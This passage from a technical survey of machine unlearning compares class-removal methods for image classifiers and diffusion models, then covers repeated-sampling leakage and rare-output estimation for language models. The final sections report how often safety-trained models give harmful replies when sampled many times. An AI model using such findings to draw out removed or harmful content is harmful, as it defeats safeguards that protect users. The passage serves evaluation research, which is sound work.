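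2√2 × √I / (γ(1 − a)),

where γ now stands for the lowest probability that the model gives to any token of the text in either context. With a = 0.5, γ = 0.01 and I = 0.0001, the limit is 5.7 nats. But no probability in this example is below 0.01, so the difference could never exceed ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even without unlearning. To bring the limit down to 0.1 nats, I would have to fall to about 0.00000003.

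## Unlearning a class in image classifiers

Renormalising gives the smallest change to a model's outputs, but the goal of data deletion is to match the outputs of a model retrained without the deleted data. It is hard to check whether the two agree in a large language model, because training one twice costs so much. The comparison is easy with image classifiers. Researchers can train many networks on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, with and without one of the classes. They can then show pictures from the missing class to both kinds of network and compare the probabilities.

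### Automobiles become trucks

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on the nine CIFAR-10 classes other than automobile. This network usually classifies pictures of automobiles as trucks. They then took a network trained on all ten classes, set its automobile probability to zero and renormalised. On automobile pictures, this gave truck a far lower probability than the network trained without automobiles did. When they removed frogs instead, the network trained without frogs again concentrated its probability on a few classes, but the renormalised probabilities were not concentrated in this way.

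They attribute the gap to similarity between classes, and the way classifiers train suggests how it arises. For a picture labelled automobile, each training step lowers every other class's logit in proportion to that class's current probability. Training therefore lowers the logit for truck, the most likely mistake, more than the logit for cat. A network that never trains on automobiles doesn't get these updates, so it never learns to tell automobiles from trucks. Renormalising removes automobile from the possible answers but keeps what the network learned about separating the two.

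Because of this gap, the renormalised distribution is the wrong target for data deletion, even when the forget set is a whole class and the network has only ten output classes.

### Tilted Reweighting

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues correct the target with a method called Tilted Reweighting (TREW). It renormalises and then tilts the result towards classes that resemble the forgotten one:

q(y) = r(y) exp(β s_y) / Σ r(j) exp(β s_j)

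Here r is the renormalised distribution for a given picture, s_y measures how similar class y is to the forgotten class, and β sets the strength of the tilt. At β = 0 the target is r.

Suppose a network has only four classes and gives an automobile picture probabilities of 0.95 for automobile, 0.03 for truck, 0.015 for ship and 0.005 for cat. Removing automobile and renormalising gives truck 0.6, ship 0.3 and cat 0.1. If the similarities to automobile are 0.2 for truck, 0.05 for ship and 0 for cat, then β = 10 multiplies these three probabilities by 7.39, 1.65 and 1. Renormalising again gives truck 0.882, ship 0.098 and cat 0.020.

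The paper supports this target with two propositions. Proposition 3.1 states that q is the information projection of the original distribution onto the set of distributions that exclude the forgotten class and have a chosen average similarity c. This is maximum-entropy reweighting with two constraints, the strict exclusion of one class and a fixed average. The proposition allows c to equal the highest or lowest similarity score, but a finite β exists only if c lies strictly between them.

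Nobody knows the right c without a retrained model, so Proposition 3.2 asks which values of β help. Let F(β) be the forward KL divergence between the retrained model's distribution and the tilted target, with the retrained model in first place. F is convex, and its minimum is at the value β_t that gives the target the same average similarity as the retrained model. If β_t is positive, every β up to β_t brings the target closer to the retrained model than plain renormalising does. Going too far is also safe up to a point, because F(β) ≤ F(0) whenever

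0 < β ≤ β_t + √(2Δ/v),

where Δ = F(0) − F(β_t) and v is an upper limit on the variance of the similarity scores under the tilted distributions.

If the retrained model in the invented example gave truck 0.90, ship 0.08 and cat 0.02, the divergence would be 0.227 nats for the renormalised target and 0.002 nats for the tilt with β = 10. The best value of β, β_t, would be about 11. The proposition would guarantee that the tilt improves on the renormalised target for β up to about 19, and the actual limit would be about 32.

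The proposition assumes that β_t is positive, meaning the retrained model favours similar classes more than the renormalised distribution does. Only experiments can establish this. The value of β_t also differs between pictures, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use β = 10 for every picture, class and dataset in their comparisons. They calculate the similarities from the network's last layer, which has one list of weights for each class. They compress each list to 32 numbers, measure the angles between the compressed lists and convert the results into scores that add up to 1.

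In practice the scores differ so little that the tilt is much milder than in the invented example. For automobiles, the cosine similarities are 0.937 for truck, 0.922 for ship and 0.919 for airplane. With β = 10, the tilt raises truck's odds against an average remaining class by only about 40 per cent.

The network then trains for ten passes through the data on a loss with two parts:

−Σ log p_θ(correct label | x) over retained pictures − Σ Σ_y q(y | x) log p_θ(y | x) over forgotten pictures,

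where p_θ is the network in training. The retained pictures keep their labels, while the second part fits the forgotten ones to the tilted target by forward KL.

### Testing whether a class was in the training data

Most tests of class unlearning check only that the network no longer gives the forgotten label. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues designed one that looks at the other labels, the class membership inference attack. It works as follows:

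1. Take a network retrained without automobiles. For each remaining class, such as truck, train a simple classifier to tell trucks from other pictures by their truck logit alone.
2. Measure the share of automobile pictures that this classifier accepts as trucks. The remaining class with the highest share, averaged over three retrained networks, is the forgotten class's nearest neighbour.
3. Train the classifier for that neighbour again, now with logits from the unlearned network, and measure the share of automobiles it accepts.
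4. Compare the two shares. A large gap shows that the network once trained on automobiles.

The table gives the percentage accepted for one class in each of three datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 contains pictures in 100 classes. SalUn changes only the weights most relevant to the forgotten data, and SCRUB trains a copy of the network to imitate the original only on retained data.

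| Method | MNIST: 8 as 3 | CIFAR-10: automobile as truck | CIFAR-100: beaver as shrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 74.6 | 90.1 | 74.9 |
| TREW | 71.3 | 83.6 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning on retained pictures | 58.7 | 76.7 | 56.8 |
| Random labels | 46.1 | 35.2 | 11.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| SCRUB | 8.1 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| SalUn | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

After unlearning with SalUn, the network never labels an automobile correctly, but it also hardly ever mistakes one for a truck. It still separates the two classes, which a network never trained on automobiles would not do. Maps of the networks' internal features also show this difference. The retrained network and the TREW network mix automobiles with trucks, while the SalUn network keeps automobiles in a separate cluster.

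An attacker doesn't need the original training data. In another experiment, the attacker trained a single reference network on the half of CIFAR-10 that the target network had not used. The share accepted as trucks was 83.1 per cent for the retrained network, 86.1 for TREW, 66.8 for fine-tuning and 2.1 for SalUn.

TREW's lead over simple fine-tuning is less certain than its lead over SalUn. Averaged over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the scores were 95.3 for the retrained network, 95.8 for TREW and 84.8 for fine-tuning, but the reported spreads were 10.9, 13.7 and 11.6 respectively. Much of that spread may be variation between classes, so comparing the methods class by class would be more informative. The same people designed the method and the test around the same observation, so TREW was designed to improve what the test measures.

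Jamie Hayes and colleagues designed an independent test, U-LiRA. The attacker trains their own copies of the unlearned and retrained networks, called shadow models, and uses them to judge which kind of network produced a given prediction. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With three shadow models of each kind, the attacker was right 71.1 per cent of the time for TREW, 71.9 for SCRUB, 72.6 for fine-tuning and 97.5 for SalUn. A version of TREW that updates only two randomly chosen layers did best, with the attacker right 67.7 per cent of the time.

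Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), calls the method TRW and the class membership test MIA-NN. It reports that TRW narrows the U-LiRA gap to retrained models by 19 per cent compared with the best earlier method. The later paper repeats this figure, which fits the two-layer version of the method. By that paper's numbers, the full method narrows the gap by less than 4 per cent, from 21.9 points to 21.1.

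Neither version loses much accuracy on the other classes. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, TREW classified 94.3 per cent of retained pictures correctly, compared with 94.8 per cent for the retrained networks.

### What the tilt adds to renormalising

The most direct evidence on the renormalised target comes from changing only β in training. The results are for automobiles in CIFAR-10.

| β | Automobiles accepted as trucks (%) | Accuracy on other classes (%) |
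|---|---|---|
| 0 (renormalised) | 47.2 | 94.4 |
| 5 | 76.1 | 94.4 |
| 10 | 82.1 | 94.3 |
| 15 | 87.8 | 93.8 |
| 20 | 98.6 | 77.7 |
| *Retrained* | 90.1 | 94.6 |

The renormalised target moved the network only about halfway to the retrained one. It did worse than fine-tuning on retained pictures, which scored 76.7 without any target for automobiles. This may be because the renormalised target trains the network to keep the original ratios, whereas fine-tuning lets them change.

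A mild tilt closed most of the gap, which is surprising because it changes the odds so little. The test counts the pictures that cross a threshold, so a small shift shared by all automobile pictures could carry many of them across. At β = 20 the score was 98.6, further from the retrained network's 90.1 than the 87.8 at β = 15, and accuracy on the other classes collapsed. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues nevertheless describe this result as even stronger protection. When they gave each picture its own similarity scores, the test's score at the default setting fell from 82.1 to 65.6. They think retrained networks treat all pictures of a forgotten class much alike, so a finer measure mostly adds noise.

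Exact renormalisation gives the same distribution whichever outcome is removed first, but repeated training doesn't. When the researchers removed ten CIFAR-100 classes one after another, accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 72.6 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent when they removed all ten at once. The average class membership score also fell, from 96.3 after one removal to 87.1 after ten. The researchers suspect that later removals disturb the features that earlier ones had adjusted.

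### Linear filtration

One of the earliest methods for removing a class needs no training. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning: Linear Filtration for Logit-based Classifiers*, edit only the last layer of the network. They compute the average logits for each class and construct a linear map that deletes the forgotten class's logit. The map leaves the remaining average logits unchanged for the other classes, and shifts those for the forgotten class so that their mean equals the mean for the other classes. Multiplying this map into the last layer's weights gives a new layer, and the operator can delete the old one.

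Suppose the average airplane picture has logits of 8 for airplane and −2, −4 and −6 for three other classes, and that the non-airplane logits average 1 on pictures of those other classes. Deleting the airplane logit leaves a mean of −4, so linear filtration adds 5 to each remaining logit to bring the mean to 1, giving 3, 1 and −1. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 both before and after the shift, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. This is also true for each individual picture, although the size of the shift varies. Linear filtration in this form therefore produces exactly the renormalised distribution, as does deleting the airplane logit without any shift.

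The shift matters only to someone who can read the logits, so a service that returns only probabilities would gain nothing from it. Baumhauer and colleagues trained 100 small networks on all of CIFAR-10 and another 100 on the same data without airplanes. They then tested whether a classifier could use the logits for airplane pictures to tell the two groups apart. When they only removed the airplane logit, the best of their three classifiers was right about 80 per cent of the time. After the shift, it was right about 57 per cent of the time. The predicted labels were the same with and without the shift.

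Their results also suggest that renormalising doesn't always give different probabilities from retraining. For airplane pictures, the average renormalised probabilities closely matched those of the retrained networks. However, their networks classified only 69 per cent of test pictures correctly, compared with about 95 per cent for the ResNet-18 networks in the automobile experiment. A weak network still confuses similar classes, so the ratios between its probabilities may be closer to those of a network that never learned to tell those classes apart. The averages could also match even if the probabilities for individual pictures differ.

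Linear filtration changes only the last layer, and Baumhauer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is shallow. They also point out that because their standard concerns only outputs, anyone could meet it by training a new network and keeping the old one hidden behind it.

### Training on the forgotten class alone

TREW needs the retained pictures, which a company may have deleted or may not be allowed to keep. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes DELETE, which trains only on pictures from the forgotten class. For each picture, a frozen copy of the original network produces the target output, with the forgotten class's logit set to minus infinity. This target is exactly the original distribution renormalised over the remaining classes, and DELETE trains the network to match it using forward KL.

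They developed it as an alternative to relabelling, which gives each forgotten picture a single wrong label. Relabelling sets the target probability of that label to 1, so it discards the ratios among the other classes. The table shows accuracy on test pictures from the remaining classes. Its last column covers methods that also work without retained data.

| Removed | Retrained | DELETE | Best other method |
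|---|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| One class of CIFAR-100 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 71.7 |
| 20 classes of CIFAR-100 | 80.4 | 79.3 | 64.9 |
| One class of Tiny ImageNet | 64.4 | 62.2 | 60.3 |

DELETE reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to zero, except when it removed 20 classes, where accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent. It also worked when Zhou and colleagues froze the last layer, so the network had to change its internal features instead of just suppressing a logit.

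They then tried leaving some of the forgotten class's probability in the target. With a quarter left, the network still recognised 37 per cent of that class's test pictures, and with half left, it recognised 77 per cent. They also tried flattening the ratios among the other classes by dividing the logits by a constant before computing the target. This had no effect on forgetting, but accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 classes fell from 95.0 per cent to 76.9 when they divided by 5 and to 18.8 when they divided by 15.

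The original ratios therefore also keep the shared weights steady while the network trains on a single class. This explains how DELETE can do so well with a target that differs from the retrained distribution. Accuracy on the remaining classes shows whether the network kept its other abilities, but not whether its outputs for automobiles match those of a retrained network. Zhou and colleagues show a few pictures of dogs that their method, like retraining, labels as cats or cows. But they didn't measure the full distribution on forgotten pictures, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues didn't include DELETE in their comparison. The closest evidence is the score of 47.2 at β = 0, which comes from the same target with retained pictures added.

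*RKLU* (Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni, 2026) also trains only on forgotten data with forward KL, but it divides the removed probability equally among the remaining classes. This gives the distribution closest to the original in Euclidean distance and preserves the order of the remaining classes, but not their ratios. In the invented example, each remaining class receives a third of 0.95.

| Class | Original | Renormalised (DELETE) | TREW | RKLU |
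|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 0.03 | 0.600 | 0.882 | 0.347 |
| Ship | 0.015 | 0.300 | 0.098 | 0.332 |
| Cat | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.322 |

RKLU's target comes closer to uniform the more certain the original network was, but accuracy did not collapse as it had with DELETE's flattened targets. After removing one class of Tiny ImageNet from ResNet-18, Kumar and colleagues report an accuracy of 66.5 per cent on the retained data, compared with 66.3 for retraining and 70.2 for the original network. With MobileNetV2, a smaller network, accuracy was 63.6 per cent, compared with 67.1 for retraining and 71.9 for the original. Zhou and colleagues also removed one class of Tiny ImageNet from ResNet-18, but they had trained the network from scratch, whereas Kumar and colleagues started from a pretrained one. Kumar and colleagues didn't test a renormalised target,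 so it remains unclear how much the equal shares reduced accuracy.

RKLU did worse when the removed pictures closely resembled retained ones. Kumar and colleagues removed the baby class from a group that also contains boys, girls, men and women. ResNet-18's accuracy on the retained data was then 73.0 per cent, compared with 82.9 for a retrained network. They also tried removing 500 individual CIFAR-10 pictures from MobileNetV2. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures fell from 97.8 to 62.8 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary test pictures also fell, from 94.2 to 70.2. A target that excludes the correct label is a poor choice for individual pictures, since a retrained network would still recognise most of them.

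### AdaProb

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaProb*, start from uniform outputs and then move away from them, because an attacker could easily spot pictures with exactly equal probabilities. Their method has three steps:

1. Give every forgotten picture equal probabilities for all classes, including its own, and keep the original outputs for the retained pictures. Add up the total probability that each class now receives over the whole dataset.
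2. Find the outputs closest to the original ones that have the same class totals. Closeness is the sum of reverse KL divergences over all pictures, with a weight λ on the retained ones.
3. Train the network to match these outputs.

The second step is again an information projection, so its exact solution is a tilt. The tilt multiplies each original probability by a factor that depends only on the class, then rescales the results for each picture. At the default λ = 1, forgotten and retained pictures get the same factors. Two pictures with identical original outputs would therefore get identical targets, even if only one is in the forget set.

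The targets in AdaProb's experiments were probably not this exact solution to the stated problem, because the results don't fit it. In a CIFAR-10 test, the retrained network misclassified 26.7 per cent of the forgotten pictures, while AdaProb's network misclassified 25.4 per cent of them and none of the retained ones.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested privacy with an attacker who sees only the network's loss on each picture and guesses whether the picture was in the forget set or was never used in training. After AdaProb removed a whole class from ResNet-18, the attacker was right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as for a retrained network. But the loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so this attack can't detect errors in how the network divides the remaining probability among the other labels.

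They also measured the KL divergence between AdaProb's outputs and the retrained network's on forgotten pictures, with AdaProb's outputs as the first argument. The divergence was lower for AdaProb than for SCRUB in four of five settings. The exception was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it was 7.89 for AdaProb and 7.79 for SCRUB. If the unit is nats, AdaProb's probabilities in that setting typically differed from the retrained network's by a factor of more than 2,000.

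## Unwanted content without a sharp boundary

An operator who wants to stop an image generator from imitating a living painter has no list of outcomes to exclude. The operator usually has examples, such as scans of her paintings, or a prompt that makes the model imitate her. Either one describes an unwanted distribution, u, which gives some probability to a vast range of pictures, including ordinary landscapes that nobody objects to, so excluding everything that u allows would leave the model almost nothing to generate.

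### A minimum distance from the unwanted distribution

The usual replacement for exclusion is a minimum divergence b from u:

minimise KL(q‖p) over all distributions q with KL(q‖u) ≥ b.

Strict exclusion has a unique solution because any mixture of permitted distributions is also permitted. Mixtures don't always have that property here. Suppose each subject is one outcome, and the painter's pictures are 20 per cent coasts, 20 per cent forests and 60 per cent streets, while the base model's shares are 40, 40 and 20 per cent. A model that paints only coasts or only forests is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, from the painter's distribution u, but an equal mixture of those two models is only 0.92 nats away. If the minimum distance b is 1.2 nats, both models are permitted and their mixture is forbidden.

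Two permitted distributions are also tied for closest to the base model, each 0.51 nats away. In one, about 86 per cent of the paintings are of coasts and 14 per cent are of forests, and the other reverses these shares.

A large divergence from u also doesn't mean that the unwanted content is gone. A model that produced only one of the painter's coasts would be far from u, because she paints many other things. Forward KL, KL(u‖q), becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to a small group of her paintings, even if the model still produces all the others.

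### Choosing which training data to delete

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, apply such a threshold to the training data instead of the model. They start with samples from an unwanted domain and a wanted one, and look for the smallest set of unwanted samples to delete before retraining. If s is the distribution of the wanted data and q describes the data left after deletion, they require

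KL(u‖q) ≥ α and KL(s‖q) ≤ ε.

They find the exact trade-off between α and ε for normal distributions with the same spread. With a variance of 1, the divergence between two of these is half the squared distance between their means. If u has mean 0 and s has mean 2, KL(u‖s) is 2 nats. Requiring α = 2 restricts q's mean to 2 or more, or −2 or less, so the permitted means form two separate half-lines with the unwanted distribution between them. The wanted distribution itself meets this requirement, with ε = 0. Requiring α = 4.5 pushes the mean to 3, which is 0.5 nats from s. In general, the smallest possible ε is

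(√α − √KL(u‖s))² for α ≥ KL(u‖s),

and zero for any smaller α.

This curve says little about deletion, because deleting every unwanted sample leaves roughly s, the point where the curve begins. Up to that point, deleting more samples improves both removal and preservation. The practical question is how few deletions are enough, and Allouah and colleagues propose the following rule:

1. Compute the mean of the wanted samples.
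2. Measure each unwanted sample's distance from that mean.
3. Delete the most distant samples, up to the chosen number.
4. Fit the model again to everything that remains.

The most distant unwanted samples shift the fitted mean furthest from the wanted mean. If the two domains overlap, many unwanted samples resemble wanted ones and do little harm. In that case, ignoring constants, deleting the most distant samples first allows a share of the unwanted samples to stay that is the square root of the share under random deletion. If random deletion could leave 25 per cent, this rule could leave 50 per cent.

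The table shows the percentage of unwanted samples that had to be deleted to reach a halfway point. For the normal distributions, that point is half the divergence that full deletion achieves. For the other datasets, it is half the original recall or accuracy on the unwanted domain.

| Data | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions, close together | 65 | 18 |
| Normal distributions, far apart | 65 | 50 |
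| Online comments with common swear words | 100 | 85 |
| Spam text messages | 90 | 75 |
| Cat pictures in CIFAR-10 | 80 | 50 |

The savings range from 15 to 72 per cent. As the theory predicts, the rule helps more when the two normal distributions are close together. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, the later version of the paper, gives savings of 15 to 82 per cent, but compares the method with deleting all the unwanted data.

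The selective column uses whichever scoring rule worked best on each dataset. For the comments, this was a variant that also favours deleting samples typical of the unwanted domain. The variant needed 16 per cent fewer deletions than random choice to reduce recall to about 0.7, while the closest equivalent of the original rule needed 11 per cent fewer. Performance on the wanted comments hardly changed until 60 per cent of the unwanted ones had been deleted, but recall on the unwanted ones also stayed near 0.88 until well past that point.

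Allouah and colleagues also prove that a predictor trained on the edited data has an average log-loss on the unwanted domain at least α − δ above the best possible, where δ is the divergence between the two domains' inputs, ignoring labels. If the domains differ in vocabulary but the same words signal toxicity in both, δ can be as large as α, which makes the bound trivial.

Selective deletion suits an operator who wants to weaken a domain's influence, but it doesn't satisfy a person who demands the deletion of their own records, because some of the data stays in the training set. If half of the cat pictures are deleted, for example, the other half remain, and a classifier that recognises cats half as often as before hasn't forgotten them.

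### Three constraints for diffusion models

Diffusion models, which include most image generators, learn to remove noise from pictures. They make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding, 2026) compares three ways to keep such a model away from an unwanted distribution. The table gives the solution for each when there is one unwanted distribution, before rescaling so that probabilities sum to one.

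| Constraint | Divergence to minimise | Solution proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖u) ≥ b | KL(q‖p) | p^(1+η) / u^η |
| KL(u‖q) ≥ b | KL(p‖q) | p − λu |
| average of u(x) under q ≤ ε | KL(q‖p) | p exp(−λu) |

Here λ is the multiplier on the constraint, and η = λ/(1 − λ) in the reverse-KL solution. The likelihood constraint in the last row defines a convex set, and the solution under that constraint is a tilt with u(x) as the feature.

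The two KL constraints aren't convex, but Khalafi and colleagues prove that searching for the best λ still finds the best distribution if the outcomes are continuous. Any two candidate distributions can be combined into a third that copies the first on part of the space of pictures and the second on the rest. By a theorem of Lyapunov, the space can be split so that the third candidate's divergences equal any chosen weighted average of the other two's. The three indivisible subjects in the landscape example don't allow such a split. The reverse-KL formula also requires λ to be below 1. The example reaches that limit at b = 0.92, so the formula gives no solution for b = 1.2.

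If the base distribution is a mixture of a wanted part s and an unwanted part u, p = (1 − w)s + wu, then setting λ = w in the forward-KL solution subtracts the unwanted part and leaves exactly s. If s and u don't overlap, this is the same as removing the unwanted outcomes from p and renormalising. The solution requires λ to be small enough that p − λu is never negative.

The reverse-KL solution can also move wanted content. Suppose pictures are points on a line and the base model produces two equally common normal clusters with variance 1, an unwanted one centred at 0 and a wanted one centred at 3. With η = 0.5, the unwanted cluster's share falls from 50 to about 3 per cent, but the centre of the wanted cluster moves from 3 to 4.5. The likelihood solution with λ = 30 reduces the unwanted share to about 4 per cent and moves the wanted peak only to about 3.2.

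This happens because the reverse-KL solution divides by a power of u. The further a picture is from the unwanted cluster, the smaller u becomes and the more the division raises the picture's probability. The factor exp(−λu), by contrast, approaches 1 as u shrinks, so it barely changes the probability of distant pictures. Khalafi and colleagues show the same effect in a plane with three clusters.

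They find the multipliers with a primal-dual algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. Hold each λ fixed and train the network to minimise its divergence from the base model plus λ times the amount by which it misses each constraint.
2. Measure the constraints again. Raise λ for each one that the network violates, and lower it, but never below zero, for each one that it meets with room to spare.

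An operator therefore chooses how much to remove instead of guessing a penalty weight. With several unwanted distributions, the method automatically gives larger weights to the ones that are hard to remove.

Khalafi and colleagues tested the forward-KL version by removing three training pictures from a model of celebrity faces. They measured removal by adding noise to each picture, having the model remove the noise, and checking how closely the result matched the picture. At the same level of removal, the model's other faces stayed closer to the original model's than when all three pictures had equal weights. The forward-KL version needs only samples of the unwanted content, while the other two versions need a diffusion model that produces it.

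For the reverse-KL version, the researchers used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and tried to keep pictures of dogs while moving away from golden retrievers, German shepherds and brown dogs. They skipped training because the formula gives the best distribution for each set of multipliers. Unequal weights again achieved the same separation as equal weights with less change to the model. This supports the choice of multipliers but is weaker evidence of how well a trained network would reproduce the resulting distribution.

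In the likelihood experiment, Khalafi and colleagues removed horses from pictures of cowboys, using a small version of Stable Diffusion. Estimating u(x) was impractical, so they used the ratio of u(x) to the base model's probability. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to the probability that a given picture shows a horse. If that probability were always 0 or 1, the constraint would reduce to exclusion with a small remainder.

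The likelihood method kept the cowboys closer to the original model's than an existing method based on reverse KL did. However, training sometimes diverged, and the results include only the runs that converged. The strictest threshold required the average horse likelihood to fall by only 30 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would hold if horses had to disappear almost completely.

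*TILDE* (George, 2026) also starts from a tilt of the base model and trains the network to learn the correction the tilt requires. It reportedly removes objects, artistic styles and characters while preserving other content better than earlier methods.

### The safe denoiser

The safe denoiser, a method for diffusion models that Kim and others introduced in 2025, stays close to strict exclusion. It assumes that every training picture is either safe or unsafe, and it changes how the model generates pictures without retraining it. According to *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), the unsafe examples can be harmful, copyrighted or private.

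At each step, the model has a noisy picture x_t and estimates the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced it. Call this estimate D. Let D_safe and D_unsafe be the same average over only the safe or only the unsafe pictures, and let w be the probability that x_t came from an unsafe picture. The law of total expectation says that the overall average is the weighted average of the two groups:

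D = (1 − w) D_safe + w D_unsafe.

Solving for D_safe gives

D_safe = (D − w D_unsafe) / (1 − w) = D + w/(1 − w) × (D − D_unsafe).

The correction therefore moves the estimate away from the unsafe average. Suppose w is 0.2 and a pixel's brightness is 0.5 in D and 0.9 in D_unsafe. The correction is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.1, so the safe estimate is 0.4. If w is close to zero, the model's estimate hardly changes.

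This applies the same subtraction, p − wu, to averages at each noise level. If all the quantities were exact, generating with D_safe would sample from the training distribution conditioned on the sample being safe. This is the renormalised distribution when the base model matches its training data.

The original model supplies D, but D_unsafe and w have to be approximated. The method estimates D_unsafe from a set of unsafe examples, called the negation set, giving more weight to those most likely to have produced x_t. The odds w/(1 − w) are harder to compute. They equal the sum of the probabilities of reaching x_t from each unsafe picture, divided by the same sum over the safe ones. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) points out that the second sum covers most of the training set and would have to be recomputed at every step, which makes the exact value intractable.

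Errors in D_unsafe matter most when w, the weight on the unsafe set, is close to 1. At w = 0.99, the correction multiplies D − D_unsafe by 99, so an error of 0.01 in D_unsafe shifts the result by 0.99.

The quality of the negation set also limits the method. With Gaussian noise, an example's weight falls off exponentially with its squared distance from the noisy picture, and more steeply as the noise decreases. So broad resemblance to an unsafe example is enough to trigger a correction early in generation, but only close copies are likely to trigger one near the end. Unsafe content unlike anything in the negation set may get almost no correction.

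*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* applies the same idea to models that generate text by gradually restoring corrupted tokens. If the denoiser outputs a set of token probabilities at each position, overestimating w can make the corrected values negative. Suppose a token has probability 0.10 under the model and 0.60 under the unsafe distribution. With w = 0.2, its corrected value would be (0.10 − 0.12)/0.8 = −0.025. The true w cannot exceed 1/6 here, because above that value the unsafe texts alone would contribute more than the token's total probability of 0.10.

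## What tests find after removal

A model can pass a removal test and still produce the removed answer if the test drew too few samples or used only one wording. The knowledge may also remain in the weights, and further training can bring it back. Other models pass only because unlearning damaged them so badly that they also answer unrelated questions poorly.

### Repeated sampling

If a model gives a removed answer with probability ε, the answer appears at least once in k samples with probability

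1 − (1 − ε)^k.

If the removed outcomes keep a total probability of ε = 0.001, the chance of seeing at least one of them is about 10 per cent in 100 independent samples and 63 per cent in 1,000. Under the renormalised distribution, the chance would be zero however many samples are drawn, but a trained softmax always leaves a positive ε.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the effect in unlearned models. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected highest score among k answers to the same question. On TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, an answer scores 1 if a second model judges that it implies the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. They drew n = 200 answers to each question. If c of these leak, a random selection of k contains at least one leak with probability

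1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A single leak among the 200 answers gives 0.005 for k = 1 and 0.64 for k = 128.

The table shows averages for Llama-3.2-1B, sampled at temperature 1. LoUK is an earlier unlearning method, PMC trains the model on answers that it generates and a preference model selects, and RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' method.

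| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. The retrained model's score makes this less clear, because that model was never trained on the answers and still scores 0.622 with 128 attempts. Most of NPO's 0.745 may therefore come from guesses or errors by the judging model. A correct guess violates output exclusion but not data deletion. For example, one question in the news benchmark is about the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. At least one of 64 answers from the NPO model gave the correct number, 669, but so did at least one from the retrained model.

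Leak rates also vary widely between questions, which the averages don't show. If every question leaked at NPO's average rate of 0.206, 128 samples would almost always include a leak. The actual figure is 0.745, which means that some questions leak often and others hardly ever. Putting an average rate into the formula would therefore overestimate the number of questions that leak.

Leakage depends strongly on decoding. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, then sets the rest to zero and renormalises. On TOFU, leakage barely rose with k when p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but it did rise when p was 1, even at temperature 0.2. Truncation therefore hides a small ε only from users who can't change p.

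RULE samples answers to the forget questions, adds the ones that leak to the forget set and trains again, much as RePULSe searches for bad outputs to train against. RULE's low score on TOFU was measured on the same questions it trained on, so the score doesn't show how the model responds to other wordings. On the news benchmark, where the score measures word overlap, RULE reduced leakage at k = 128 only to 0.68, compared with 0.94 for NPO. It also retained less knowledge, scoring 0.20 to NPO's 0.30.

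### Estimating very small probabilities

Sampling can't measure a probability much smaller than one divided by the number of samples. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, the outcome then almost never appears in the samples, whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that sampling one reply per request can miss many of the requests that sometimes produce harmful replies. They sent 313 harmful requests to models with safety training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of them. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Errors by the classifier that defines harm also accumulate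 over this many samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one harmless reply for 63 per cent of the requests.

To avoid drawing so many samples, they use importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful replies more often, and correct for the alteration:

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) × q(yᵢ)/s(yᵢ),

where q is the model under test, s is the altered copy, and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose q gives one harmful reply a probability of 0.0001 and s gives it 0.2. About 100 of 500 samples from s will be that reply, each with a weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. With 500 samples from q itself, there would be a 95 per cent chance of never seeing the reply.

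Angell and colleagues make the altered copy by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The main danger is that the samples will usually miss a kind of harmful reply that q sometimes gives but s almost never does, which makes the estimate too low.

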